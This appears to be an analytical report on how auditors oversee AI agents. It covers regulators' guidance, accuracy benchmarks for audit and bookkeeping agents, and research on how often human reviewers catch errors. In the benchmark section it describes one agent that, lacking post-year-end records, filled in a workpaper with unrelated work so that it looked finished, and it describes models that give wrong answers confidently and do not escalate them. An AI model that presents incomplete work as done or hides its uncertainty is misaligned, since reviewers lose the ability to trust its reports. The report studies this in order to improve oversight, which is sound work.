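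The firm considered a more complex system that might have removed the need to read the minutes. It doubted that current models could produce consistently high-quality summaries, and judged that having an auditor read the minutes was a more efficient way to gain confidence. A company may have a dozen sets of minutes a year, and building and testing a system good enough to replace the reading could take far more effort than the reading itself.

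### Contract selection: nobody checks each classification

The other tool chooses customer contracts for auditors to test when they audit revenue. It looks for contracts with a higher risk that the company recorded revenue wrongly.

The model extracts passages that may indicate risk. Some indicators are plain, such as a refund clause or an unusually long term. The model uses a separate prompt to assess each indicator that needs evaluation, such as whether the customer takes control of the goods gradually or all at once. Another component then turns the indicators into a risk score. Auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold and can see which indicators led to its selection.

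Under the firm's method, the auditor reviews whether the overall result fits their understanding of the company, but no one is required to check each contract's classification. While the tool runs, a person steps in only if it escalates a passage that it can't extract or evaluate with enough certainty. When auditors test the selected contracts, they also watch for signs that the tool has assessed risk incorrectly in the others.

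To decide how good the tool must be, the firm works out how much assurance it needs about revenue beyond what its other procedures will provide. Selecting and testing risky contracts has to supply that remainder. The firm compares the tool with other ways of choosing risky items, and lowers the threshold if it needs to catch more. It makes these decisions using professional judgement, without a formula for the required accuracy.

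### Why the two tools get different checks

The designs have a lot in common, as the table shows, but only one requires the auditor to read all the source material.

| Feature | Board minutes | Contract selection |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists write and test the prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Output cites the source passages | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor reads all the source material | Yes | No |
| Further audit testing of the items the tool picks out | Not a fixed step | Always |
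| Firm can adjust a threshold to allow for errors | No | Yes |
| Firm relies on test results as a guide to live performance | Only in part | Yes |

The importance of the account does not explain the placement of the closer check either. Revenue is often one of the riskiest figures in an audit, so under a rule of "more risk, more review" the contracts would get the closer check.

The main difference is that auditors test every contract the tool selects, so selecting a harmless one takes some extra time but doesn't make the audit worse. The firm can therefore lower the threshold for selection and accept many such mistakes in order to miss fewer risky contracts. A summary of minutes has no such threshold, and if it omits a lawsuit, the auditor has nothing to follow up. The direct way to find the omission is to read the minutes.

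The contract tool is also easier to test, because the firm can give it contracts whose risk indicators are already known and count how many it finds. A year's minutes have no single correct summary, so testers have to judge a summary's quality. Since nobody routinely corrects the contract tool's classifications, the FRC considers its performance in testing a good proxy for its performance on audits. This is reasonable only if the client's contracts resemble the ones in the test, so the firm tests contracts from different sectors and sets criteria for when teams may use the tool.

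Testing the selected contracts doesn't protect against the tool's most harmful mistake, leaving out a risky contract. Suppose a company has 400 contracts, 20 of them risky, and the tool selects 30, including 16 of the risky ones. The auditors test those 30 and have no particular reason to open the other 370, which include the remaining four risky contracts. If they also opened 37 of the 370 at random, they would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding any of the four. Over ten similar audits, the firm would almost certainly find at least one missed contract. A random check of rejected contracts is weak protection for a single audit but a useful way for the firm to monitor the tool. The FRC recommends monitoring in general, but its example does not include this check.

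### Escalation and confident mistakes

The contract tool's only control points depend on the model flagging its own uncertainty, and the FRC gives reasons to doubt that it will. The FRC warns that a tool may sound confident when it is wrong, and that the model coordinating an agent may state unsupported conclusions with too much confidence. It adds that some models are more prone to this than others. The FRC gives no data on how often escalation catches an error.

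The firm in the example tests escalation by giving the tool some intentionally ambiguous contracts. This shows whether the model escalates contracts that the testers already know are doubtful. A harder case is a clear contract that the model misreads. For example, a contract for a machine might have a delivery clause on page 3 and a clause on page 40 under which the customer takes control only after testing the machine. If the model uses the delivery clause and misses the later one, it has a plausible answer and no obvious reason to escalate.

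The number of escalations is also a poor measure of whether the system works. Suppose a model evaluates 1,000 passages and gets 50 wrong. It escalates 60 passages, but only ten of those are ones it got wrong, so it fails to escalate 40 errors. The useful measure is the share of its wrong answers that the model escalates, which here is 20%. A firm that already tests accuracy on contracts with known answers could calculate this share from the same tests.

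The FRC describes several design features that could trigger a human check without relying on the model's confidence in its answer. A fixed rule could send every contract above a certain value to an auditor. A word search could flag any contract that contains refund wording but for which the model reported no refund clause. A second model could evaluate the same passage, and a person could review any disagreement. The FRC considers this more useful when the two models are different, because their capabilities and biases may also differ. Both models could still make the same mistake, so a person would also need to check some passages on which they agree.

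India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA), said in July 2026 that an agent that selects and tests audit samples needs more scrutiny than a simple translation tool, according to Financial Express' *NFRA’s first tech guidance warns auditors of AI risks*. The FRC's contract example involves a similar agent, and the two positions are compatible if the scrutiny takes place mainly before the firm approves the tool. The NFRA also tells firms not to rely on a vendor's accuracy claims without evaluating the tool themselves, so a vendor's test results alone would not justify lighter review.

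The NFRA is more direct than the FRC about how reviewers behave. Business Standard's *AI cannot replace auditor judgement, flags automation bias in audits* reports that the NFRA predicts people will challenge fluent machine output less than they would a colleague's work, and that it tells reviewers to counter this consciously. The NFRA also expects firms to monitor tools throughout their working life and reapprove them when necessary. The press accounts of its paper give no figure for the share of items that a person should check.

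### The international board's work in 2026

The IAASB, which writes the international standards, began by holding eight roundtables in the second half of 2025 with 243 participants, including auditors, regulators, investors and academics. According to its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (February 2026), participants expected agents eventually to coordinate whole audits and regarded human-in-the-loop oversight as "non-negotiable".

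That agreement does little to establish how much review is needed. Both of the FRC's examples keep a human in the loop, but in one the auditor must read all the minutes, while in the other nobody has to check how the tool classified each contract. In addition, the roundtables collected opinions, so they cannot show which arrangement catches more errors.

Participants considered ISA 220 and ISQM 1, the standard on a firm's system of quality management, strong enough to cover AI. But they listed directing, supervising and reviewing work done with AI tools among the practical difficulties. Some firms had adopted tiered certification and procedures for escalating unusual tool behaviour, and the IAASB found that adoption varied significantly between firms.

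In December 2025 the board chose to respond with non-authoritative guidance, which it can publish and update faster than a standard. The drawback is that a firm may depart from such guidance as long as it complies with the standards, which do not specify how much review is needed.

In August 2026 the board also proposed changes to some binding standards, namely ISA 330 on responding to risks, ISA 500 on audit evidence and ISA 520 on analytical procedures, in which auditors compare figures with what they expect. The IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* lists automated tools and the growing volume and variety of information among the reasons for the changes. According to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026), the proposals include a new definition of audit evidence, more emphasis on the purpose of each procedure, and stronger requirements on whether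 information is relevant and reliable.

The emphasis on purpose could give a reviewer of the sales test firmer grounds to reject a workpaper that matches every invoice but ignores the shipping dates. Stronger rules on reliability could also lead the reviewer to ask whether the shipping record came from the carrier or the client. But the proposals are unlikely to specify how many rows a reviewer should check. The duty to review a team's work is in ISA 220, which is not one of the three standards, and Grant Thornton Malta describes the proposals as based on principles, not on specific technologies.

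The proposals are also not final. The board asked for comments by 15 December 2026, according to Accounting Today's *IAASB proposes to revise audit standards for new tech risks*. The IAASB (2026) still lists technology-related terminology among its open issues, after many comments on an earlier draft of ISA 500, and is looking at the standards that use the phrase "automated tools and techniques".

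On 11 November 2026 the IAASB published the first of four guides in its *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*, which covers how to apply its quality management standards to AI tools. Guide 1 explains what such a tool is, the stages of its life, the responsibilities of the firm and the audit team, and how firms can assess the risks to quality, but it adds no requirements.

Guide 3, on the use and oversight of AI tools during an audit, is the most relevant to human checks. The IAASB expects to publish it in April or May 2027, after Guide 2 on what firms should do before deployment. Guide 4, on monitoring tools after deployment, should follow in July or August as part of a combined edition. These dates could change, but if the board keeps to them, many auditors of companies with a December year-end will have signed their 2026 reports before Guide 3 appears.

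### The American position

The PCAOB first described auditors' use of generative AI in a July 2024 staff note, based on conversations with audit firms and companies. The firms then used it mainly for administrative work and research, such as drafting routine text or searching accounting guidance. They told the staff that people still had to supervise the work and take responsibility for it.

The note is now mainly of historical interest. When a tool finds an accounting rule, an auditor can check the answer by reading the rule, but an agent that matches thousands of sales produces far more results than one person can easily check. The note gives no method for choosing which of them to check.

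The PCAOB has also run a data and technology research project on whether companies' and auditors' growing use of technology calls for guidance, new standards or other action. The project creates no duties for auditors, so the binding standard for reviewing an agent's workpaper is still AS 1201, which sets a general requirement to supervise in proportion to risk and ability.

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), a professional body that does not regulate listed-company audits, issued a practice aid for auditors in October 2026. Bacudo (2026) reported in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* that one part covers companies' use of AI in their financial reporting and the other covers auditors' own tools. The AICPA advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its reporting. This affects where to place human checks because the client's AI may have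 produced the records that the auditor's agent reads. A reviewer who compares the agent's table with those records will not find errors in the records themselves.

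## How often agents get audit work wrong

The right amount of checking depends partly on how often the agent makes mistakes, but neither the standards nor the regulators' guidance gives an error rate. *FinancialAuditBench*, which Huang and colleagues released in September 2026, is the test closest to a junior auditor's work. They invented six manufacturing and staffing companies and created an average of 179 files for each, including ledgers, invoices, shipping records, bank confirmations and an audit plan. To keep the figures realistic, they used statistics from real audits, with random noise added to protect the clients' confidentiality. Auditors spent more than 1,100 hours developing and reviewing the material.

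The six companies have 45 workpapers in total. In the main test, an agent had to use one company's files to fill in a blank workpaper that listed the procedures. Each of eleven AI models attempted every workpaper eight times, for a total of 3,960 attempts. In a second set of 45 tasks, the agent had to find and correct the errors in a workpaper that an agent had already filled in.

Each workpaper had about ten scored checks, such as whether it recorded a particular transaction correctly or reached the right conclusion. A strict pass means the workpaper met every check, and partial credit is the share of checks it met. A workpaper that passes may still have errors that no check covers.

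| Model (developer) | Strict pass, single attempt | Passed all eight attempts | Passed at least one of eight | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 69.17% | 44% | 87% | 95.84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 65.83% | 31% | 82% | 94.81% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 47.22% | 18% | 64% | 91.12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.17% | 18% | 64% | 89.41% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 43.61% | 13% | 76% | 90.95% |
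| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 40.28% | 7% | 64% | 88.66% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39.44% | 13% | 67% | 89.62% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 33.06% | 2% | 60% | 88.31% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | 29.44% | 16% | 58% | 87.56% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 28.89% | 0% | 58% | 86.01% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 27.50% | 18% | 44% | 87.88% |

### Why the two scores differ so much

Every model scored above 85% on partial credit, but the best one produced a fully correct workpaper only 69% of the time. Most of the gap arises because a fully correct workpaper must meet every check. If Opus 5.5 had a 95.84% chance of meeting each of ten independent checks, it would meet all ten in 65% of attempts (0.9584¹⁰). The same calculation gives 39% for GPT-6 Astra and 22% for Kimi K3. The actual rates are a few points higher, which would happen if an agent's errors tended to fall in the same workpapers.

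These scores mean that errors are rare but widely spread. A reviewer who received all 45 workpapers from Opus 5.5 would be looking for roughly 19 failed checks among 450, in about 14 workpapers.

Neither score measures how much an error matters. Partial credit counts a wrong conclusion about revenue the same as a missing detail, and a single small error is enough to fail under strict scoring. The audit risk formula requires the share of material misstatements that an agent would overlook, which the strict failure rate therefore does not measure.

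### Revenue and receivables are the weak areas

Results varied far more between audit areas than between models. The table gives the average strict pass rate across all eleven models, along with the auditors' estimates of how long each workpaper takes by hand.

| Workpaper | Strict pass | Estimated time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Journal-entry completeness | 94.51% | 2–4 hours |
| Accounts payable | 68.18% | 4–6 hours |
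| Cash | 56.06% | 3–5 hours |
| Fixed assets | 54.17% | 2–4 hours |
| Debt | 52.08% | 3–5 hours |
| Journal-entry risk testing | 16.86% | 6–10 hours |
| Revenue | 7.58% | 8–12 hours |
| Accounts receivable | 4.17% | 6–10 hours |

The completeness test checks whether the client has handed over all its accounting entries, mostly by adding up and comparing totals. Risk testing searches those entries for signs of error or fraud. The three areas with the lowest pass rates are also the three that take auditors longest, so the low rates may be partly because longer work offers more chances to go wrong.

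Only one in 24 attempts at accounts receivable passed, though the models' partial credit ranged from 79% to 89%. At those rates, ten independent checks would produce a higher pass rate. Either these workpapers have more checks than average, or most attempts failed the same few checks. In the second case, a reviewer could catch many of the errors by going straight to those checks.

A model's overall rank also doesn't reliably predict its rank in a particular audit area. GPT-6 Astra came fourth on partial credit overall but first on revenue, with 88.63% against 87.60% for Opus 5.5. A firm that wants an agent for the year-end sales test would have to compare models on that test.

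The agents took a median of seven to twelve minutes per workpaper. The auditors' estimates of two to twelve hours exclude senior review and rework, so the actual time saved depends on how long people spend checking and fixing the agents' work. Huang and colleagues noticed that agents often wrote in sentence fragments and formatted cells badly, which made their workpapers slower to review.

### The same model at different settings

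Users can choose how much a model reasons before it answers. Most models in the main test ran at medium reasoning effort, and Huang and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra at four other settings. Its strict pass rate rose from 23.61% at the lowest setting to 43.61% at medium and 71.11% at the highest. The highest setting took about 25 minutes and cost $8.27 per workpaper, compared with three minutes and $1.32 at the lowest.

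Astra at full effort slightly outperformed Opus 5.5 at medium effort, so the ranking in the first table partly reflects the settings. A firm's certification should specify the effort setting as well as the model, because an administrator who lowers the setting to save money could cut the number of passing workpapers by two-thirds without changing the model. Saving $7 on a workpaper also isn't worthwhile if an auditor then has to spend an hour correcting it. Even at the highest setting, 29% of attempts failed at least one check.

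The agents normally worked by typing commands, but many audit firms use software that has to be operated by mouse and keyboard. When Astra filled in eight workpapers that way, four passed, close to its 55% pass rate with commands. It took 283 minutes instead of 65, and it left so many windows open that its work was hard to follow. Anyone supervising it as it worked would have had the same difficulty.

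### Four recurring errors

Auditors compared the agents' workpapers with reference versions and found four recurring kinds of error. A single mistake could belong to more than one kind.

Agents sometimes changed one part of a workpaper without accounting for how the change affected other parts. In one example, an agent added figures to a table, and the column total then included amounts that did not belong in it. A reviewer who asks what the total should include has a fair chance of catching this error from the workpaper alone.

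Agents also stopped searching too early, as with the overlooked shipping log. To challenge this, a reviewer has to know or find out what else is in the files.

Agents also repeatedly chose poor evidence, such as the client's own cash receipts report. A reviewer has to check where each document came from to catch this error.

The last kind of error was completing items that should have been left open. Auditors examine events after the year-end, such as a customer's bankruptcy in January, because these can affect the accounts. One agent had no records from after the year-end and instead documented work on the current year's transactions, in what looks like a finished workpaper.

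Three of these four kinds of error are hard to see in the workpaper itself. A reviewer who checks that the cells are filled in and the totals agree would probably miss most of them.

### Running the agent again

The eight attempts at each workpaper show that the agent's mistakes are not random. This makes it less reliable to look for errors by running the agent twice and comparing the answers. That check is easy, and it works well for random mistakes because a second run would rarely repeat them.

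Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on 20 of the 45 workpapers (44.44%). If every workpaper had been equally hard for it and the attempts independent, it would have done so on about 5% (0.6917⁸). It failed all eight attempts on six workpapers (about 13%), whereas under the same assumptions that would happen on fewer than one in 10,000. On the remaining 19, it passed some attempts and failed others, with an overall pass rate of about 59%.

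When Opus 5.5 failed a workpaper, a second attempt also failed about two-thirds of the time, so failures are concentrated in particular workpapers. In practice nobody has the answer key, so comparing two runs can only show where they differ. In about 19% of pairs, one run passed and the other failed, and comparing them would reveal a difference but not which run was right. In about 21%, both failed, and comparing them would miss any error the runs shared.

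Models with similar average scores can also differ in how predictable they are. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each passed a little over a quarter of single attempts. Kimi passed 58% of the workpapers at least once in eight attempts, but none of them all eight times. Gemini passed 18% every time and failed 56% every time. A firm could plan around Gemini's weaknesses more easily, since it could learn from testing which workpapers not to give it. Kimi's successes are harder to rely on because it may fail the same workpaper on the next run.

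### When one agent reviews another's work

The review tasks tested whether an agent could replace some of the human checking. For each task, Huang and colleagues took a finished workpaper from a randomly chosen model, gave it to ten reviewing models, and told them to fix errors and leave correct work alone. Only 28.89% of these workpapers passed before review.

All ten models improved the average. Opus 5.5 did best, raising the strict pass rate to 62.22% (from 13 workpapers to 28). GPT-6 Astra raised it only to 33.33% (a net gain of two workpapers). Each model reviewed each workpaper once, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

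Partial credit roughly indicates how many individual errors the reviewing agents removed. On average, the workpapers failed 12.66% of checks before review and 5.43% after review by Opus 5.5, a net reduction of 57%. The reduction was 24% for Astra and about 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Human reviewers also miss errors, so these figures alone do not show that agents are worse reviewers than people.

Some workpapers scored lower after review, which means the reviewing agent had damaged correct work. Letting an agent edit directly carries this risk. It would be safer for the agent to propose corrections for an auditor to accept or reject, though *FinancialAuditBench* did not test that.

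The reviewing agent's own ability also limits what it can fix. After Opus 5.5 reviewed the workpapers, 38% still failed a check, compared with 31% when Opus 5.5 did the work from scratch. If some workpapers are hard for agents in general, a second agent helps least on the ones the first is most likely to get wrong.

### What the test leaves out

Real client files are messier than the invented ones in the test. The graders excluded parts of workpapers affected by missing or inconsistent information, to avoid penalising agents for faults in the test. On a real audit, those parts would still need an answer and might well contain more errors. The test also covers only two industries, and people had already planned the work and assessed the risks.

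The agents could not contact anyone. A junior auditor who finds no shipping record can ask the client or the freight carrier, and knowing when to ask is a large part of the job.

Huang and colleagues could afford to have auditors complete only some of the workpapers, and those auditors varied in experience, so there is no measure of how accurate people would be on the same set. A junior auditor might also fail a test that allows no mistakes in ten checks. The results therefore do not establish that agents are less accurate than the people they would replace.

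Five of the eight authors are affiliated with Modus Audit, an audit-software company that funded or otherwise supported the research. The two lead authors did the work while employed there. The company could benefit if auditors come to see agents as useful assistants. The authors have published the tasks and grading code, so others can check the results.

### Bookkeeping tests: the right documents, the wrong treatment

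*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a related test, gave nine models 160 bookkeeping tasks at ten invented companies, such as reconciling accounts and calculating expenses to record at month-end. To check that the tasks were fair, independent experts solved 20 of them without seeing the answers, which provides a partial human comparison. Their solutions fully matched the reference answers on 19 tasks and differed on only 3 of 276 grading criteria.

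The models did much worse. Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of one of the models in *FinancialAuditBench*, met 56.4% of criteria on average and completed 9.5% of single attempts without a failure. No model got more than 2.6% of tasks right on all eight attempts, and 93 of the 160 tasks were never fully solved by any model.

These figures overstate how often agents fail at ordinary bookkeeping. Models had scored consistently well on the original pool of 599 tasks, so Benchek and colleagues kept only the companies whose tasks were hardest. They also excluded audit work and tasks where the right response was to refuse or ask for clarification.

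Benchek and colleagues used a language model to classify 74 poor attempts by the three best models. Between 59% and 79% of each model's failures were reasoning errors, and none were errors in using software tools. The agents often found the right documents and then applied the wrong rule. Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

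In another task, a law firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 paid to contract lawyers as an expense instead of an asset. Muse Spark 1.1 compared the asset account with the supporting schedule, found zero in both and reported that they agreed. It had not opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the cost. A human reviewer who repeated the comparison would get the same match, because both records left out the $23,500.

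### Figures that match the source and are still wrong

Auditors spend much of their time tracing figures to source documents. *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrow version of this with 67 cases from companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Each agent had to find a reported figure and recalculate it from related figures in the same filing. The best combination of model and software got 54.73% right.

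Agents rarely picked the wrong figure. Claude Sonnet 5, running in a simple framework (the software that manages a model's steps and its access to tools) called ReAct, picked the wrong reported figure in 2.5% of cases but got the recalculation wrong in 47.8%. A reviewer with limited time would do better to repeat the calculation than to check the copied figure.

The framework also made a large difference. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 15.9% in ReAct and 46.8% in another framework, OpenClaw. But Benchek and colleagues found that a framework designed for accounting raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average. The results probably differ because 59% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers in ReAct had an invalid format, which better software can prevent, while the bookkeeping failures in Benchek and colleagues' study came mainly from poor reasoning. Either result is a reason for a firm to test the complete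 system rather than rely on the model's published scores.

An agent can copy a figure correctly from its source and still give the wrong answer. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions about company filings. It checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether it meant what the agent claimed. When asked how many shares in the games company Take-Two the Point72 investment group held, Astra answered 256, which a filing lists as the holding of one firm in the group. The group as a whole held 2,854,645 shares.

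Errors of this type made up between 67.5% and 81.8% of each agent's failing claims. Other examples involved the wrong period or unit. For instance, Opus 5.5 read a column of dollars as thousands and turned $542 into $0.54 million. On questions about the total holdings of investment groups, about 91% of the numbers matched their source, but fewer than half had the right meaning.

Zhu and colleagues chose filings with known traps and limited how many passages the agents could retrieve, so some errors occurred because the agent never retrieved the evidence it needed. The share of such errors may be lower in ordinary audit work. But the agent that copies an invoice date into the shipping date column makes the same type of mistake, since the date is in the documents. A reviewer who only confirms that each value appears in the source will accept it. The reviewer also has to confirm which company,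 period, unit and event the value refers to.

### Fraud and missing information

Fraud is harder to test because the documents may agree with one another and still mislead. In *AuditFraudBench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether each of 294 passages from the filings of companies the SEC later disciplined was misleading. GPT-5.5 flagged 4.1% of them, and the best-performing model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, flagged 24.5%.

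The test does not show that agents miss 75% to 96% of fraud. All the passages were misleading, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The models also saw each passage alone, without the ledgers, contracts or bank records an auditor would have. One passage reported that revenue at the newspaper publisher Tribune had risen by 2%, or $131 million, but the fraud lay in inflated circulation figures, which the passage did not mention. An experienced auditor shown only that passage would also have had little reason to suspect fraud.

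The models' explanations are better evidence of a weakness. According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 checked passages for false statements but not for omissions, and it treated candour as a sign of honesty. For example, MQ Associates, which ran medical imaging centres, wrote that its growth had lagged the market. The model classed this as balanced disclosure, although the company had overstated the amounts it expected to collect from customers.

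In a separate task, the models read a description of the misconduct and assigned it to one of five categories. GPT-5.5 was right 52.2% of the time, compared with 37% for always choosing the most common category. These models are older than the best ones in *FinancialAuditBench*, so current models may do better.

A model could also reach the correct answer for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash both flagged a passage from Premier Financial Bancorp because it gave total assets of $62 million alongside loans of $332 million, which is impossible. The actual fraud involved fictitious loans and hidden losses. An auditor who accepted the models' explanation might have corrected the asset figure and left the fictitious loans in the accounts.

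## How well people catch errors in work they review

Researchers have tested how well auditors catch errors by planting mistakes in workpapers supposedly prepared by a human colleague and counting how many the auditors notice. Reviewers usually found half of the errors or fewer. There appears to be no published figure for workpapers prepared by an AI agent, so these results are the best available baseline.

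### Three errors in one workpaper

In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, 132 audit seniors from one international firm reviewed a colleague's search for unrecorded liabilities. In this audit test, an auditor checks payments and invoices from around the year-end for debts the company left out of its accounts. The seniors received the workpaper, the list of unpaid bills, a list of payments and the related invoices.

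The researchers had planted three errors. The preparer had swapped invoice details between items in the sample, overlooked that one expense belonged partly to another period, and left out a payment that was large enough to require testing. On average, the seniors found 1.17 of the three errors, or 39%. The seniors were familiar with the work. They had an average of 33 months' audit experience, 98% had reviewed workpapers before, and 96% had prepared or reviewed this kind of test.

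The number of errors found also varied more between seniors than chance would explain. The standard deviation was 1.00 errors, but it would have been about 0.85 at most if all the seniors had been equally good at finding each error. An average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a particular reviewer will catch errors.

The 39% is in line with older research. In *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that detection rates rarely exceeded 50% even in highly simplified settings, and fell below 50% in somewhat more realistic ones.

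It is hard to tell whether detection rates on real audits are higher or lower than in the experiment. The experiment's rates are for one person's review, and on a real audit a manager and a partner may look at the work afterwards. The senior can also question the preparer and may know the client well. But the seniors in the experiment had only one workpaper to review, during a training session, with no client waiting and no other files to finish.

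### Seniors and managers notice different errors

Researchers divide workpaper errors into two kinds. Mechanical errors are wrong calculations or wrongly copied numbers. Conceptual errors are misapplied procedures or misread results, such as accepting evidence that does not answer the question. According to Gold and colleagues, a 1994 experiment by Ramsay found that seniors were better at detecting mechanical errors and managers were better at detecting conceptual ones. Later work found that staff auditors, who rank below seniors, were better than seniors at detecting mechanical errors but worse at detecting conceptual ones.

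Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, found the same split when they combined the results of seniors and managers who had worked separately. A manager's review therefore does more than recheck for the errors the senior was looking for.

This pattern could be a problem when agents prepare the work. Many of the agents' errors in *FinancialAuditBench* are conceptual, such as relying on a client's own report. If agents copy numbers more accurately than juniors but choose evidence less well, the senior, who usually reads the work most closely, would be the reviewer less likely to notice what is wrong. A firm could have a manager check the source of each document in high-risk tests, even where the senior has already agreed the amounts.

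Specialised reviews, in which each reviewer looks for only one kind of error, did not make audits more efficient, according to Bamber and Ramsay in *Workpaper Reviews*. They report that accounting firms had considered such reviews for human work because managers spend more than half their time on review. Gold and colleagues add that reviewers who looked for every kind of error detected more than those who looked for one. A list of an agent's known weak points is therefore a useful place to start, but a reviewer who checks only the list may miss errors that a general reading would have caught.

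Knowing the client's industry helps more. In an experiment by Owhoso and colleagues, cited by Gold and colleagues, industry specialists caught 75% of the errors that were common in their own industry. That rate may not hold for work done by agents, because a specialist knows which mistakes people tend to make in, say, a bank's accounts, and an agent may make different ones.

### Experience helps, but confidence is a poor guide

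Reviewers seem to benefit from having done the work themselves. In an experiment by Carrasco (2016), staff auditors who did basic audit tasks before reviewing workpapers found more mechanical errors than those who only reviewed. Agents are now taking over this kind of task. The result suggests that firms should keep having juniors do some of the matching by hand, though the experiment measured a short-term effect and can't show how good a reviewer somebody becomes after years of checking agents.

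The seniors in *Coaching Today's Auditors* also found more errors if they had more general audit experience. But those who had reviewed this kind of test before found fewer than others with similar general experience. The researchers suggest that familiarity may have made them overconfident. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the result narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance and the researchers could not assign past experience at random.

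*Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found experimentally that reviewers were too sure of their judgements about errors in workpapers, and that seniors were no better than staff auditors at judging their own accuracy. A senior's confidence in an agent's table is therefore weak evidence that the table is correct.

Partners also have trouble predicting which errors their subordinates will catch. Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski (2008), in *Can Audit Partners Predict Subordinates' Ability to Detect Errors?*, compared partners' predictions with the errors that managers and seniors found. The partners predicted better for mechanical errors than for conceptual ones, but no better for frequent and important errors than for rare and minor ones. A partner who decides that one senior's review of the agent's work is enough may be making this kind of prediction with even less experience to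 draw on.

A reviewer's opinion of the preparer also affects the review. In *Are There Interactive Effects of Subordinate and Client Competence* (2015), highly experienced managers and partners judged work differently depending on how competent they thought the subordinate was. This can be sensible, since good staff need less checking. But reviewers may base their opinion of an agent on the firm's certification or on how well the agent writes, and these may not reflect how often it makes errors on the test under review.

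### What reviewers lose when there is no one to teach

Reviewers are also supposed to train the people whose work they read. In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, two doctoral students who had been audit managers rated each senior's review comments for effort put into teaching. A comment asking whether the client recorded a bill elsewhere would score higher than an instruction to fix a row. Seniors whose comments scored 1.7 points higher on the ten-point scale found, on average, about 0.35 more of the three errors. They also took longer, so part of the difference may come from general effort.

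The published version still reports a link between coaching and detection, according to the abstract on a list from NC State (2024). The link is an association, however, and giving reviewers a reason to coach did not by itself raise the number of errors they found. Seniors randomly assigned to be told that the preparer would probably return the following year had more reason to coach, but they found an average of 1.11 errors, against 1.23 for seniors who expected the preparer to leave.

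A senior who reviews an agent's workpaper has no junior to teach and may just fix the cell that is wrong. If a first-year auditor ran the agent and signed as preparer, the senior can still ask that person why a packing list was enough evidence. The senior has to think about the evidence to write that question, which may be why reviewers who coach also tend to catch more errors.

A detection rate leaves out two other ways human preparers contribute. Gold and colleagues note that auditors do better work when they know someone will review it. An agent has no reputation to protect, so this benefit depends on the person running the agent. Preparers may also notice their own mistakes later, when they reopen the file for another reason.

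Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors from German firms how willing they would be to report an error they discovered after the review was over. The auditors were more willing if their office treated errors as something to learn from than if it looked for someone to blame. They were also more willing to report their own error than a colleague's. Both effects appeared for mechanical errors but not for conceptual ones. The experiment did not include AI, so it is unclear whether auditors would regard an agent's error as theirs to report.

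### Reviewing on a screen

Auditors review an agent's work on a screen, and some older experiments found that screens made reviewers less effective. In *The effect of electronic audit environments on performance*, 48 auditors from one Big Four firm, with an average of six and a half years' experience, looked for planted errors. Those who worked electronically found fewer errors than those who worked on paper, and were worse at using the errors to judge whether a borrower had met its loan conditions.

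Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel compared electronic review with face-to-face review in *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation*. The electronic reviewers had weaker documentation but did not recognise this or compensate for it, and their own judgements suffered. Auditors are now more used to screens, so the difference between screen and paper may have shrunk. The lack of a conversation is more likely to still matter, because a junior asked in person about the shipping records may hesitate, and the senior can then examine those records more closely.

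### Auditors sometimes trust AI too little

Experienced auditors have sometimes rejected what a machine produces, contrary to what the warnings about automation bias might suggest. Mark Peecher, Sebastian Stirnkorb, Isaac Yamoah and Christian Pietsch ran two experiments, published as *Coping with Changing Skill Requirements* (2025). They expected auditors who feel weak in digital skills to defend themselves by dismissing advice based on AI.

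The participants were experienced auditors in the Netherlands, who worked on paper and in person. Before the audit case, some wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest, according to Moone (2026), in *Study*. All of them then received advice from a specialist. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were always the same, according to the researchers' article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026). The specialist differed only in having relied more or less on AI.

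Auditors who had written about their weakest skill gave less weight to the advice when it relied more on AI. They also thought the specialist was less competent and the advice was worse. Auditors who had written about their strongest skill did not react this way. The second experiment added a neutral comparison group, who wrote about their commute. Auditors who had written about their strongest skill gave AI-based advice more weight than this group did. Moone describes the effects as strong but gives no figures for their size.

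The advice in these experiments was good, so relying on it more was always an improvement. The results therefore cannot show whether thinking about one's strengths makes an auditor better at telling good AI output from bad. It might also make someone more willing to accept a wrong answer. The auditors also received the AI's output through a human specialist, which is different from reading an agent's workpaper directly.

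Too little trust in an agent can make an audit worse. Suppose an agent correctly reports that a sale recorded in December shipped in January. If a senior auditor assumes the agent misread the date and clears the exception without opening the shipping record, the auditor lets through an error the agent had caught. The usual measures of review don't capture this because they count the errors a reviewer finds, not the correct findings a reviewer dismisses.

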